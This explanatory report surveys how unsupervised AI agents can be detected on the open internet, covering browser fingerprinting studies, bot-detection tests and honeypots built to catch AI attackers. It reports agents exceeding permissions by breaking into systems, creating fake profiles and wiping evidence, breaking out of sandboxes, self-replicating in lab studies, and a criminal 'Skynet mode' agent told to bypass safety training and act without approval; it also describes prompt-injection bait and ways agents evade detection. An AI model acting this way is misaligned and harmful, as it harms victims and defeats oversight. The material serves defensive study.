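# How to tell whether unsupervised AI agents are operating on the open internet, and why the question is hard to settle

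## What counts as an unsupervised AI agent on the open internet?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses an action and other software carries it out. These agents browse websites, send email, run code and post on social media. An agent is unsupervised if no person directs or reviews its actions while it runs, even if a person started it.

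Unsupervised AI agents became a public concern in 2026. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026), a scholar of technology law writes that OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face and government sites, Anthropic's Claude broke into four companies, and Google's Gemini broke into three during security experiments. Newspapers mostly call these agents "rogue", a word that now covers quite different things. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* includes a model that hacked its way out of a closed test environment, models whose testers had given them internet access, and an agent that wrote a derogatory post about a software developer who had refused its code. Anyone who counts unsupervised agents, or claims there are none, first has to say which of these qualify.

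### The agent loop

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of undeclared agents on office computers, defines an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a web browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The model can be on the same machine or reached over the internet. Engineers use the term "harness" for the software around the model that runs the loop and supplies the tools.

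Suppose somebody sets up an agent to answer questions on a gardening forum. The harness sends the model a block of text containing the instruction, a list of available tools and an initially empty record of what has happened so far. The model returns a text request to open the newest thread with one of the tools. The harness opens the page, adds its contents to the record and sends everything back to the model. The model then returns a few sentences about tomato blight and a request to post them. The harness posts them through the forum's reply form, adds the forum's confirmation to the record and sends the updated text to the model, which chooses the next action. The loop ends when the model returns a message that the task is complete, the harness reaches a limit on time or money, or somebody stops it.

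A failed step does not by itself end the loop. The software engineer Carl Brown, interviewed in KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026), says that an agent that hits an obstacle repeatedly sends the chatbot the same question, "What do I do next?", and tries each answer until its budget runs out. Much of the behaviour that looks like determination may come from this repetition alone.

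The forum's owner can see little of this. The model often runs on its provider's computers while the harness runs somewhere else, and the forum receives requests only from the harness. The owner also cannot tell whether a person took part, because the forum receives the same reply about tomato blight whether the harness holds each request until somebody clicks "approve" or sends every request automatically.

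### Four kinds of supervision

How much a person takes part is therefore a choice about the harness, and need not depend on how capable the model is. This is the central point of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. By this definition, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has a lot of autonomy, while a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little.

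The least autonomous agent in the public debate is one whose operator (the person or organisation that runs it) approves each step. Having a human approver is a weaker condition. Feng and colleagues rank agents by the user's role, from one who drives the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) restatement of this scheme, the agent turns to an approver only in specified risk scenarios. An agent with a human approver can therefore take a long series of steps that nobody has looked at, and its operator can still truthfully say that a person was involved.

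Another kind of unsupervised agent is one that is authorised but left running without review. In September 2026 the public radio station KALW received a story pitch from a freelance reporter called Driel, who had no work samples because it was "an AI agent, days old". Driel came from iLands, a platform on which people create AI companions that do small jobs for tokens and go dormant when the tokens run out. Other people had received similar messages, some of them pleading for work. The station's reporter traced the messages to what looked like faulty code that had led the agents to act as if their tokens were nearly gone. Nobody seems to have chosen KALW as a recipient, but the people who built the platform had given the agents their own email accounts and equipped them to send such messages.

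An agent is authorised, in the sense used here, if its operator permits its actions, even if that operator is a criminal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes a malicious agent whose instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Its victims had not consented, but the agent was still authorised because its operators had permitted everything it did. They had also chosen to let it run unsupervised.

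An agent can also act outside what its operator permitted. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported such a case from its own work. According to Scientific American, agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions on the open internet while attempting a cybersecurity challenge, and the Mythos 5 agent took most of them. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. Because the Institute operated the agents and the two companies only developed the models, the Institute's statement that it had not sanctioned the actions is strong evidence that the agents exceeded their permissions.

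In other cases, people dispute what the agents were permitted to do. The journalist Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that OpenAI's agents did unexpected things when they got into government databases, but that OpenAI does not appear to have restricted them from doing so. A security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* similarly blames the people who relaxed the controls and set a goal without foreseeing how the models would reach it. Higgins has only thin evidence that there were no restrictions. He infers this from a post by OpenAI's chief executive about a review still in progress. But he has found a real gap in the category. Permission might mean the written instructions, the technical barriers, or what the operator would have said if asked. An agent that breaks into a server with no barrier in its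 way and no rule against it is within bounds on the first two readings and almost certainly outside them on the last. The server's owner cannot tell which reading applies, because the operator holds the instructions.

The remaining case is the operatorless agent, which keeps itself running with no person or organisation in charge of it. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, describes how one might arise in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). An agent finds a way to run on computers outside its developer's control, and either pays for them or runs at the expense of someone who does not know it is there. Even then, somebody owns the machine and could switch the agent off if they found it. An agent forgotten on a rented server is a borderline case, but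 it is better described as neglected than as operatorless because the customer renting the server is still responsible for it.

Researchers have built parts of an agent that runs without an operator in the laboratory. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether small open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run) could copy themselves from one cheap device to another. To do this, a model has to find a target, gain the right to run code there, transfer its own files, start running on the new device and repeat the procedure. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) reports that only one model completed the whole cycle, on emulated devices with an access port that required no authentication, and that Anthropic acknowledges it has not publicly demonstrated a replicator spreading among real consumer devices. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts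 self-replicating?* reports that Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms and botnets at Georgia Tech, expects self-replicating models to appear in the future.

These distinctions affect how to read general statements about autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, citing a 2025 work. No publicly confirmed case contradicts this if "fully autonomous" means that an agent has no operator, but if it means that nobody reviews what the agent does, the statement was already wrong when the review appeared.

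### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

The categories above describe the relation between an agent and its operator. Sourbut's essay *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (9 October 2026) sorts incidents by what the agent does: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or trickery, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means getting out of the agent's own confinement, usually a sandbox, which is a computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. Sourbut judges that both have happened, while full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

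Sourbut's categories do not correspond to the kinds of supervision. The criminal agent that Symantec found was ordered to break in, while the agents in the UK tests broke their operator's rules. A victim looking at a compromised server might find much the same traces in both cases. Driel neither broke into a system nor escaped from one, and falls under none of Sourbut's categories. A search limited to rogue activity would miss every agent that sends email, posts comments or edits pages without review but breaks no rules, and there may well be far more of these than rogue agents.

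Sourbut's judgement that full escape remains hypothetical also rests on the incidents that people have discovered and reported. It summarises that record fairly, but the record would not include an agent that had escaped and gone unnoticed.

### What a sighting has to establish

Someone who reports an unsupervised agent on the internet is making three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a language model is choosing the actions, that no person is steering it, and that a particular party runs it. Establishing who runs an agent, and on which model, is called attribution.

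A program's behaviour may not show whether a language model is acting at all. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. An ordinary installation script, like an agent, holds a connection to a remote server while it runs commands. On the researchers' test computer, two detection rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin. To tell agents from twins, they had to identify the remote service and the software, which they could do because their detector ran on the computer itself. A website has no such access to its visitors' computers.

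Proof that a model wrote a text would not show that the model acted unsupervised. A person may have read and approved the text, or pasted it in by hand. Speed and round-the-clock activity suggest automation, but a person can still direct an automated system, for example by choosing its targets every morning. An agent's description of itself is also weak evidence, since anyone can sign an email as an AI agent.

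Attribution can also fail. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, recount that the intrusion at Hugging Face looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group but came from an unreleased OpenAI model. Account names are little help. Moody (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, notes that agents on a German-language wiki imitated an administrator's username by replacing a letter with a near-identical Cyrillic one. Even the account that pays for the model can mislead investigators. The agent that Symantec found ran on hijacked models, so the account being billed belonged to another victim.

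### Who can see what

The evidence for these claims lies with different parties, and none of the outside observers holds all of it.

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Requests, their timing, movements on the page, submitted text | The instructions, the model, any approval step |
| Social media or email platform | Account history, sign-up details, links between accounts | Where the text came from, who reviewed it |
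| Model provider | Instructions, model output, requested actions, the paying account | Use of copies that run elsewhere; a person at the harness |
| Cloud host | The customer, payments, the rented machine, its connections | The content of encrypted traffic, the purpose of the work |
| Outside researcher | Public posts and edits, visits to decoy systems, published records | Private logs of any of the others |

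The operator holds the best evidence on supervision, because the harness can record every approval or the lack of one. Operators who wish to stay hidden will not publish those records. They can also exclude other observers through their choice of how the agent reaches a model. Canale and Soulis list four routes an agent may use: directly, through a reseller that offers hundreds of models, through a relay under an arbitrary web address, or from an open-weight model on the same machine. A relay hides the provider from anyone who watches the network. Running a model on the operator's own machine involves no provider or cloud host and creates no traffic to a model service that anyone could notice.

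### The vocabulary of detection

Any method that sorts agents from people will miss some agents and flag some visitors or accounts that are not agents. Researchers measure these errors separately. Sensitivity is the share of real agents that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-agents that it flags. A site owner can raise sensitivity by flagging more readily, but this usually produces more false positives, so both figures are needed to judge a detector.

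The base rate is the share of all visitors or accounts that are agents. It does not depend on the detector's quality, but it affects how much anyone should trust a flag. When agents are rare, even a detector that seldom errs may flag more people than agents, because it checks far more people.

To measure a detector's sensitivity or false positives, researchers need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which visitors or accounts are agents. Canale and Soulis had it because they built the test, with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless programs, and ran it five times. Their detector flagged none of the harmless programs and found every agent in most of the runs. In only about one scan out of three did it catch an agent that worked intermittently, so sensitivity can depend heavily on the kind of agent. They caution that the test is too small to rank detectors.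 Half of the programs in it were agents, and no website should assume that proportion among its visitors. On the open internet, ground truth comes mainly from operators who admit to running an agent and researchers who release their own.

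## What traces does an AI agent leave on the websites it visits?

A website first receives a visitor's network address, then the opening message of an encrypted connection, then a request for a page. If the visitor's browser runs the page's scripts, those scripts can also read the browser's settings and record each click, keystroke and scroll. A single signal seldom identifies the type of visitor, so researchers combine many into a set that does, called a fingerprint. With an agent, nearly all the signals come from the harness and the browser it controls. The language model affects them only through the actions it chooses and the time it takes to choose them.

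### The network address and the connection

Every request carries an IP address, the number the website sends its reply to. Commercial databases record which addresses belong to data centres, and since few people browse from a data centre, an agent running in the cloud can stand out immediately. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to honeysites, websites they had built to record visitors. A reputation service classed 88% of the addresses used by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent as data-centre addresses. For the cloud versions of two other agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, the figures were 2% and 1%, because their traffic went through home internet connections. An agent running on its user's own computer has that person's address.

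Before encryption starts, the browser sends a readable list of the encryption methods and optional features it supports. The list depends on the software, so a simple page-fetching program's list differs from Chrome's. In the honeysite tests, ChatGPT Agent always sent a list that no other visitor sent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic extension, used Chrome on the researchers' own computers and sent lists that Chrome also sent when a person was using it.

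These lists are easy to misread. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed sessions from an OpenAI agent and found a list beginning with the same code as ChatGPT Agent's in 39% of them. They concluded that the agent was using Firefox. The honeysite results make that doubtful, because there the code came from an agent whose browser identified itself as Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and the honeysite researchers' own copies of Firefox sent different lists. Kang and colleagues could still use the code to recognise the agent, even if they were wrong about the browser.

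### Headers and browser settings

Each page request includes headers, short fields that name the browser, its preferred language and the kinds of content it accepts. ChatGPT Agent adds a cryptographic signature that makes it easy to recognise. An operator who doesn't want to declare an agent can change the name in the headers, so detectors look for contradictions between fields.

Chrome gives its name and version in more than one header. In every request that Kang and colleagues recorded from AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, these details did not match. Every request they recorded from Browser Use combined headers in a way a normal browser would not, such as one header describing an image inside a page and another describing an address typed in by hand. Errors like these can arise when automation software writes or alters headers that the browser would otherwise fill in consistently.

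The same developer's model can send quite different headers depending on the setup it runs in. Kang and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude with "headless" Chrome, which runs without a visible window, and every request had the word "headless" in its headers. In the honeysite tests, Claude for Chrome sent the headers of an ordinary Chrome browser. Someone who had learned to recognise Claude by its headers in one setup would have missed it in the other.

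Scripts on the page can also read the screen size, the number of processor cores and the permissions the browser grants. Cloud agents often run on identical rented machines, so these values repeat from visit to visit. Fayolle and colleagues always saw ChatGPT Agent with a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, and Skyvern with 32 cores. Some agents have a "stealth" mode meant to hide such signs, but in these tests it often made the agent easier to detect, because changing one setting left it inconsistent with others. One stealth mode, for example, reported a permission state that does not exist in normal browsers.

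### Movement, typing and pauses

A person using a mouse produces a dense stream of cursor positions, scrolls in small steps, and holds the button down for a slightly different time at each click. Many agents control the browser through an automation program such as Playwright, which sends it commands directly. The browser may then record clicks with no cursor movement before them, no turns of the scroll wheel, and almost exactly the same duration for every click. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* that these differences come from the automation program, not from how the model reasons.

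Agents also differ from one another in how they behave on a web page. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents, each run 1,000 times through flight booking, online shopping and a forum discussion, with 56 students doing the same tasks. Some agents pasted text in all at once, while others typed it key by key. Some repeatedly deleted and retyped their text, and some scrolled in instantaneous jumps. Browser settings were of limited use for distinguishing agents that shared the same browser, but typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the agents from people and from each other. The researchers' detector recognised all seven agents, while the bot detection sold by Cloudflare, whose services about a fifth of websites use, caught one of them.

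How an agent reads a page may explain some of these habits. Browser Use works mainly from the page's code, and Kang and colleagues recorded no mouse movement from it. Skyvern works mainly from screenshots and moved the mouse much further than any other agent they tested. The pattern is not consistent, though, since Claude is also thought to work from screenshots but moved the mouse very little.

Pauses between bursts of actions can be a sign of a language model, since the harness must wait for a reply before each burst. Kang and colleagues could tell their agents from one another by the timing of page requests alone, because different harnesses have different rhythms, but they needed data from the whole visit. Choudhary and colleagues designed four measurements of this rhythm, expecting it to give agents away, but could drop all four without missing any agents, because the absence of mouse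 movements already separated agents from people in their data. A twenty-second gap is also ambiguous by itself, since a model may have been computing or a person may have been reading.

### Six agents against ordinary defences

Site owners mostly rely on ready-made defences, which Fayolle and colleagues tested before turning to fingerprints. They set up one unprotected honeysite and nine protected ones. Two of the protections depend on the visitor's honesty: a robots.txt file, which asks automated visitors to stay away, and a filter that blocks the declared names of known bots. Others were CAPTCHAs (tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), a calculation that the visitor's computer must complete before the page opens, and several Cloudflare products. Two sites combined different kinds of defence. An agent succeeded if it submitted a completed form with a code that the live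 page had just generated, so a stored copy of the page was not enough.

OpenClaw got through every defence with either of the two Claude models the researchers gave it. Claude for Chrome also got through them all with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with Opus 4.5 it found the right place to click in one CAPTCHA and failed to click there. ChatGPT Agent solved that CAPTCHA, then got stuck on Cloudflare's Turnstile, which checks the browser in the background. The combined defences stopped most of the other tools.

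The researchers counted 20 attempts as blocked because Claude for Chrome itself refused to solve a CAPTCHA, citing safety guidelines. A model not trained to refuse might have tried. Other agents reacted to being blocked in ways that would stand out in a server log. Skyvern sometimes reloaded the page repeatedly, or went to the CAPTCHA company's own website and entered made-up details to create an account. ChatGPT Agent went to the neighbouring honeysites and clicked buttons there.

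The results also depended on the network the researchers used. Cloudflare's free bot blocker let through cURL, a simple page-fetching program that identifies itself by name. The researchers think this happened because their requests came from university addresses with a good reputation, while the blocker mainly stops traffic from known data centres. The same agent could be blocked more or less often if someone else ran it from a different network.

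### Telling agents from people and from one another

An agent that gets past a website's defences can still be distinguished from a person. Fayolle and colleagues recorded 1,383 visits by agents, older automation tools and people, and used 80% of them to train a program to identify the type of visitor from its fingerprint. When tested on the remaining visits, the program was right 99.3% of the time using all the signals together. The agents that had passed every defence were also recognisable, mainly from their browser settings.

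*Whose Agent Are You?* focuses on identifying which agent is visiting a site. Kang and colleagues ran AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern with the same OpenAI model, so that differences between the three would come from the harness. They also ran agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with those companies' own models. Each agent visited the test site 30 times, as did each of three traditional crawlers (programs that follow links and copy pages). Thirty people visited once each. The pages contained small obstacles, such as a button that appears only when the cursor passes over a panel, or a confirmation that arrives after a delay. The researchers extracted up to 181 measurements from each visit, then trained a classifier on some of the visits and tested it on others.

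| Signals used | Accuracy in Fayolle and colleagues | Accuracy in Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% | not tested |
| Encrypted connection | 45.4% | 74.7% |
| Headers | counted with browser settings | 82.0% |
| Browser settings | 93.1% | not tested |
| Timing of requests | not tested | 100% |
| Actions on the page | not tested | 87.6% |
| All signals tested | 99.3% | 97.1% |

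The two columns come from different sets of visitors, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Within each column, the connection alone is the weakest evidence because, as with Claude for Chrome, agents that use the same browser software open connections in the same way. Kang and colleagues could hardly tell Google's agent from Anthropic's by connection or headers, but they could separate them by behaviour because Google's typed more.

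The classifier achieved a perfect score from timing only with data from the full visit. After a few requests, timing was almost useless. Even using everything available after three requests, the classifier reached an F1 score of a little over 60%. F1 falls both when the classifier misses visitors of a given type and when it wrongly assigns others to that type. A site owner who wants to keep agents away from an article has to decide after about three requests whether to block a visitor. Kang and colleagues warn that timing may also change with the task, the network and each new version of a model.

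Some of the other signals may also be artifacts of the experiment. Claude, Google's agent and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 runs. The classifier's measurements included which pages a visitor opened, so this helps to identify them, but only on this site. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers had all 30 people use one team member's laptop, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that laptop from its connections and headers. Fayolle and colleagues have a similar problem, because their human baseline was 40 visits that they made themselves from two Linux computers.

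### Detectors that had never seen an agent

Most bot detectors in use classify visitors as either people or bots. Choudhary and colleagues tested how such detectors would classify an AI agent. They trained four detectors on recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs and on simulated data for conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright.

A simple neural network classed 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. A transformer, which is a more elaborate neural network, misclassified 34.5%, and a third detector, which averages many decision trees, misclassified 30.0%. The fourth, which uses a decision-tree method called XGBoost, misclassified none.

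The researchers nevertheless call that last success brittle. XGBoost had been trained only to separate people from simulated bots, and it classified agents as bots because their sessions happened to lack scrolling and the usual mouse movements before a click. If another harness supplied those movements, the detector might no longer flag the agent. It could also mistake people who navigate by keyboard or touch screen for bots, since they too produce few mouse movements.

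To fix this, the researchers added agents to the training data as a third category. Three kinds of detector trained this way found every agent in each of 30 runs. The researchers then modified the agents to look more human, and the detectors still found them all, even at the most advanced stage, when the agents replayed real people's cursor movements. Measuring only how often the mouse moved and how much the length of clicks varied was enough to find every agent.

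This is strong evidence about Claude running through Playwright, but the improved detectors are still partly brittle. They rely on much the same absences as XGBoost did, although several measurements now record those absences, so removing any one measurement did not make detection worse. Every agent in the experiment, modified or not, controlled the browser through Playwright, and Choudhary and colleagues expect that agents that bypass this kind of interface would probably escape detection.

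The people recorded were solving CAPTCHAs and neither typed nor scrolled, while the agents filled in forms and read long pages, so a detector might have learned to distinguish the tasks rather than people from agents. Choudhary and colleagues removed every measurement connected with typing or scrolling and still found all the agents, which largely answers this objection. However, the recordings of people and agents came from different websites, and a test in which both did the same tasks would be more convincing.

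One failed detector, which used only the straightness of the cursor's path, labelled every visitor an agent. It therefore found 100% of the agents, but two thirds of its flags were wrong.

### From prepared sites to the open web

None of the high scores above measures how well a detector would work on the ordinary visitors to an ordinary website. The training data contained the same agents as the test data. Kang and colleagues held out individual visits for testing, never a whole agent, and Fayolle and colleagues split their visits at random. A classifier of this kind must assign every visitor to one of the types in its training data, so it assigns a visitor with an unfamiliar harness to the nearest type, which may well be "human".

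Choudhary's experiment comes closest to testing detectors on unfamiliar agents. Of four detectors trained without any examples of agents, three missed between 30% and 39% of them. These figures can't be used as an estimate for the open web, because the agents were all of one kind and the conventional bots were simulated. They do show how far performance can fall when a type of visitor is missing from the training data.

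False positives are harder to judge because the human samples are small. Kang's combined classifier misclassified none of the 30 people as agents, but a detector that wrongly flags 5% of people would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes among 30. If such a detector also caught every agent, then on a site with 10,000 visitors, 100 of them agents, it would flag the 100 agents and 495 people, so most flagged visitors would be people.

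The share of web page requests that come from AI agents is unknown. Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure that AI bots made 8.7% of these requests in 2025. AI bots include crawlers that collect text for training models, so the agents among them could account for much less than 8.7%. Agents that pass for people would not be counted.

Fayolle and colleagues also ran their classifier on uninvited visitors to their honeysites between January and May 2026, excluding the weeks of their own tests. They found search engines, security scanners and AI companies' crawlers, but no clear match with any of the six agents. This is weak evidence of how common agents are elsewhere, because the sites had randomly generated names and no content that anyone would send an agent to fetch. Most visitors also ran no scripts, so the classifier lacked the browser settings, which were the most informative signals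 in the laboratory.

An agent does not need a browser. A harness can fetch pages with a few lines of code, in the same way as cURL. The site owner can then easily see that the visitor is automated, but has no cursor, typing or screen size to examine. The request looks the same whether a language model or a fixed script chose the page, which is another instance of the "behavioural twin" problem.

An agent inside its user's own browser leaves plenty of evidence, but most of it comes from the user. The agent shares the user's IP address and connection, and an extension such as Claude for Chrome can also use the cookies that keep that person logged in. Fayolle and colleagues recognised this extension, but on two computers they knew well. A public website receives visits from many more combinations of computer, browser and settings. The person and the agent may also take turns within one visit.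 For example, the person logs in, the agent fills in half a form, and the person corrects and submits it. The experiments of Fayolle, Kang and Choudhary treated each visit as entirely human or entirely automated, so their accuracy figures do not cover mixed visits.

Fingerprints also go out of date because the tools change. Several of those in the honeysite study changed noticeably within its four months. A detector therefore needs recent examples of each agent it is meant to recognise, which are easy to get for a commercial product but not for a privately written harness.

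Even a correct and current fingerprint doesn't show whether a person is supervising the agent. Skyvern can ask a person to validate its steps, and a user can intervene while Claude for Chrome is working, but the website receives the same click whether or not anyone is supervising.

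## What have traps set for AI attackers caught?

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to study whoever interacts with it. It has no customers or staff, so nearly everyone who logs in is an intruder, whereas the operator of a public website has to pick agents out from among legitimate human visitors. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, note that a honeypot's owner also controls everything visitors encounter, and so can test them as well as watch them.

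Honeypots are also said to produce almost no false positives. That is true when they are used to detect malicious visitors, but not when they are used to detect AI agents, because most of their visitors are ordinary scripts that repeat the same fixed steps on one machine after another. A trap for agents needs a test that agents pass and that both scripts and people fail.

### A message that only a language model would obey

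Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, put a trap for AI attackers on the internet in 2024. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe how they modified Cowrie, an open-source program that imitates a server accepting SSH logins. SSH is the standard way to control a distant computer by typing commands. They ran their decoys on ten IP addresses in various countries and gave them sensitive-looking domain names, including one that suggested a government defence project. They also had the decoys listed on Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected machines that attackers use to find targets.

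The bait was a prompt injection, which is text placed where a language model will read it and may follow it as an instruction. It appeared in the greeting after login, in the output of common commands and in some of the files. One greeting included an "important message" with an instruction for the language model to enter a made-up command, cat8193, before continuing its task. Another text mentioned the same command but described its key only as the name of the first US president. A script working through a fixed list would never type that command, so a visitor that typed it with "Washington" had evidently understood the sentence. The server then replied with a request for a poem about the visitor's original purpose there, which Reworr and Volkov hoped would reveal its operator's instructions. They saved this request for last because, in tests, their own agents were less likely to reveal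 their instructions than to run one extra command.

A curious person could also type the command, so the researchers measured response times. They counted a visitor that followed the embedded text as a "potential" AI agent, and as a "confirmed" one if it also responded within about 1.7 seconds, the limit in the paper's second version of January 2025. Speed alone could not identify agents, because about 96% of all interactions with the decoys took less than 1.5 seconds and nearly all of those came from scripts. Together, the two tests exclude scripts, which cannot follow the embedded text, and people, who cannot respond that quickly.

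Two sessions show how the rule sorts visitors. In the first, the visitor followed the embedded instruction and responded in 1.6 seconds on average, though it never revealed its own instructions. In the second, the visitor also followed the embedded instruction, but often paused for more than ten seconds between commands. The researchers thought the second visitor was probably a person, but they could not rule out a slow agent.

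### Fourteen candidates in 21 million attempts

The first two counts come from the two versions of the paper. The third comes from a copy of the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report the fourth.

| Date of count | Attempts recorded | Potential AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 813,202 | 6 |
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 |
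| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 |
| Early 2026 | over 21 million | 14 |

Only three of the 14 also passed the timing test. "Confirmed" is too strong a word even for those three, because no operator said that the visitor was an agent. The researchers had also published the bait, so anyone could have written a script that gave the right answer immediately.

The figure of 14 also counts attempts rather than separate agents. On the dashboard, they come from seven addresses, two of which account for four attempts each. Six attempts came from two addresses that differ only in the last digit, so the same operator may well have used both. The three confirmed attempts came from three other addresses, in Hong Kong, Poland and Singapore.

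The first two counts describe the internet of late 2024, when the researchers' own test agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. It was reasonable then to conclude that agents were a tiny part of the traffic reaching these decoys, though the share of attackers who use agents can't be calculated from eight candidates in eight million attempts. The later counts are harder to interpret. The trap recorded more than four million further attempts between December 2025 and early 2026 without a new candidate, during a period when AI agents were becoming much better at hacking. Either few agents visited the trap, or they visited and ignored the bait.

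### When the bait stops working

There is good reason to doubt that the bait, prompt injection, works well. AI developers train their models to resist it because criminals use it to hijack other people's agents. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found it unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5. The paper adds that prompt injection immediately alerts the agent to a hostile environment, which makes the whole decoy useless. Reworr helped build the original trap, so this criticism is unusually well informed. Hidden text still has some uses, and outside researchers have since used it to contact agents on Tencent's cloud.

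The timing test has also become less reliable, because many newer models compute for some time before they answer. An agent that needs five seconds for each step would miss the 1.7-second limit, and an operator can add delays on purpose. The trap would still count a slow agent as "potential" if it followed the embedded text, but one that ignored the text would look like any other intruder.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed traps that require an agent to reveal information about itself before it can get what it came for. One of their decoys appears to hold passwords and keys for electrical substations. To get them, a visitor must name the model it runs on and then write several short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment. The decoy rejects placeholders and the names of retired models, which agents often give first. The researchers treat the first accepted name as the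 agent's model. If no name is accepted, they compare the visitor's writing with samples from known models.

Combining the name an agent gave with its writing style identified the right model, out of 15, in 90% to 92% of runs on the two traps that used both methods. Writing style alone was right only about half the time. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs. Accuracy based on the declared name fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy based on style fell only from 81% to 77%. An operator who knows about the trap can therefore make the declared name unreliable with a one-sentence instruction, but has more trouble disguising the model's writing style.

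A separate decoy identifies the harness. It leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the visitor gives up, because harnesses have different time limits. It also displays several passwords that some harnesses partly blank out before the model reads them. If the visitor tries to log in with a partly blanked-out password, the owner learns which harness altered it. With four harnesses, this method identified the correct one in 92% of runs.

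The experiments show that a trap can collect evidence from an agent without getting it to disobey its operator, so better resistance to prompt injection would not by itself defeat the trap. They don't show how well the new traps would pick out agents among unknown visitors, because every visitor was an agent that the researchers had launched. The most capable commercial models were also mostly absent because they refused to carry out attacks. Identifying the model and harness also doesn't reveal who is running them.

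### A decoy that poses as a model

In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec caught an attacking agent with a different kind of trap, a decoy that imitated a company's language model running on a machine without a password. Attackers look for these machines because running a model costs money. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), using somebody else's model also keeps the attackers anonymous and avoids the risk that a provider will ban their account.

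When an attacker's harness connects to a decoy posing as a model, it sends the decoy's owner its operator's instructions and list of tools. Symantec received a complete set this way, because the attackers' software had to send both in order to use a model. Palisade had to trick agents into revealing their instructions, and it rarely had the chance to try.

The instructions told the model to find vulnerable systems, break into them, steal data and install software that mines cryptocurrency for the operators. They came with about 74 tools, far more than their summary listed. One part was meant to overcome the safety training of commercial models by presenting password theft as routine programming work. Another, which the operators called "Skynet" mode, told the model to use its tools without asking permission and to keep looking for new targets.

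This is the best evidence of intended unsupervised operation that any of these traps has produced. Observers of Palisade's decoys could only infer from the visitors' speed that nobody was approving each command, whereas these operators had written that the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. This is still only evidence of what they intended. The limit doesn't show how many steps the agent took, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that the decoy did not execute the attackers' tools. Symantec's researchers have no evidence that anyone used the tool in real large-scale attacks, according to iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*.

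The size of the operation is also unknown. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* points out that Symantec's report gives neither the number of attackers nor the number of victims. The same article states that the criminals stole login details, but the other accounts say only that the agent was equipped and instructed to steal them. The other accounts are better supported, because the decoy captured a plan and not its execution.

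The security firm Zenity ran decoys similar to Symantec's. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that between March and May these decoys recorded three different operators taking over what looked like exposed model servers. One operator set up an autonomous security-testing agent and aimed it at a live French shopping site. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes instructions for the agent to run for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission, and Infobae adds that the instructions forbade it to mention the tool's name in any log. Zenity and Symantec both sell protection against such attacks, which is a reason for caution about their general warnings but matters less for the captured instructions, because those are specific.

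### Scripts that look for models

Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were searches for usable models or exposed configuration files, or attempts to use stolen access keys. None of these tasks needs a language model, so the figures shouldn't be treated as a count of agents.

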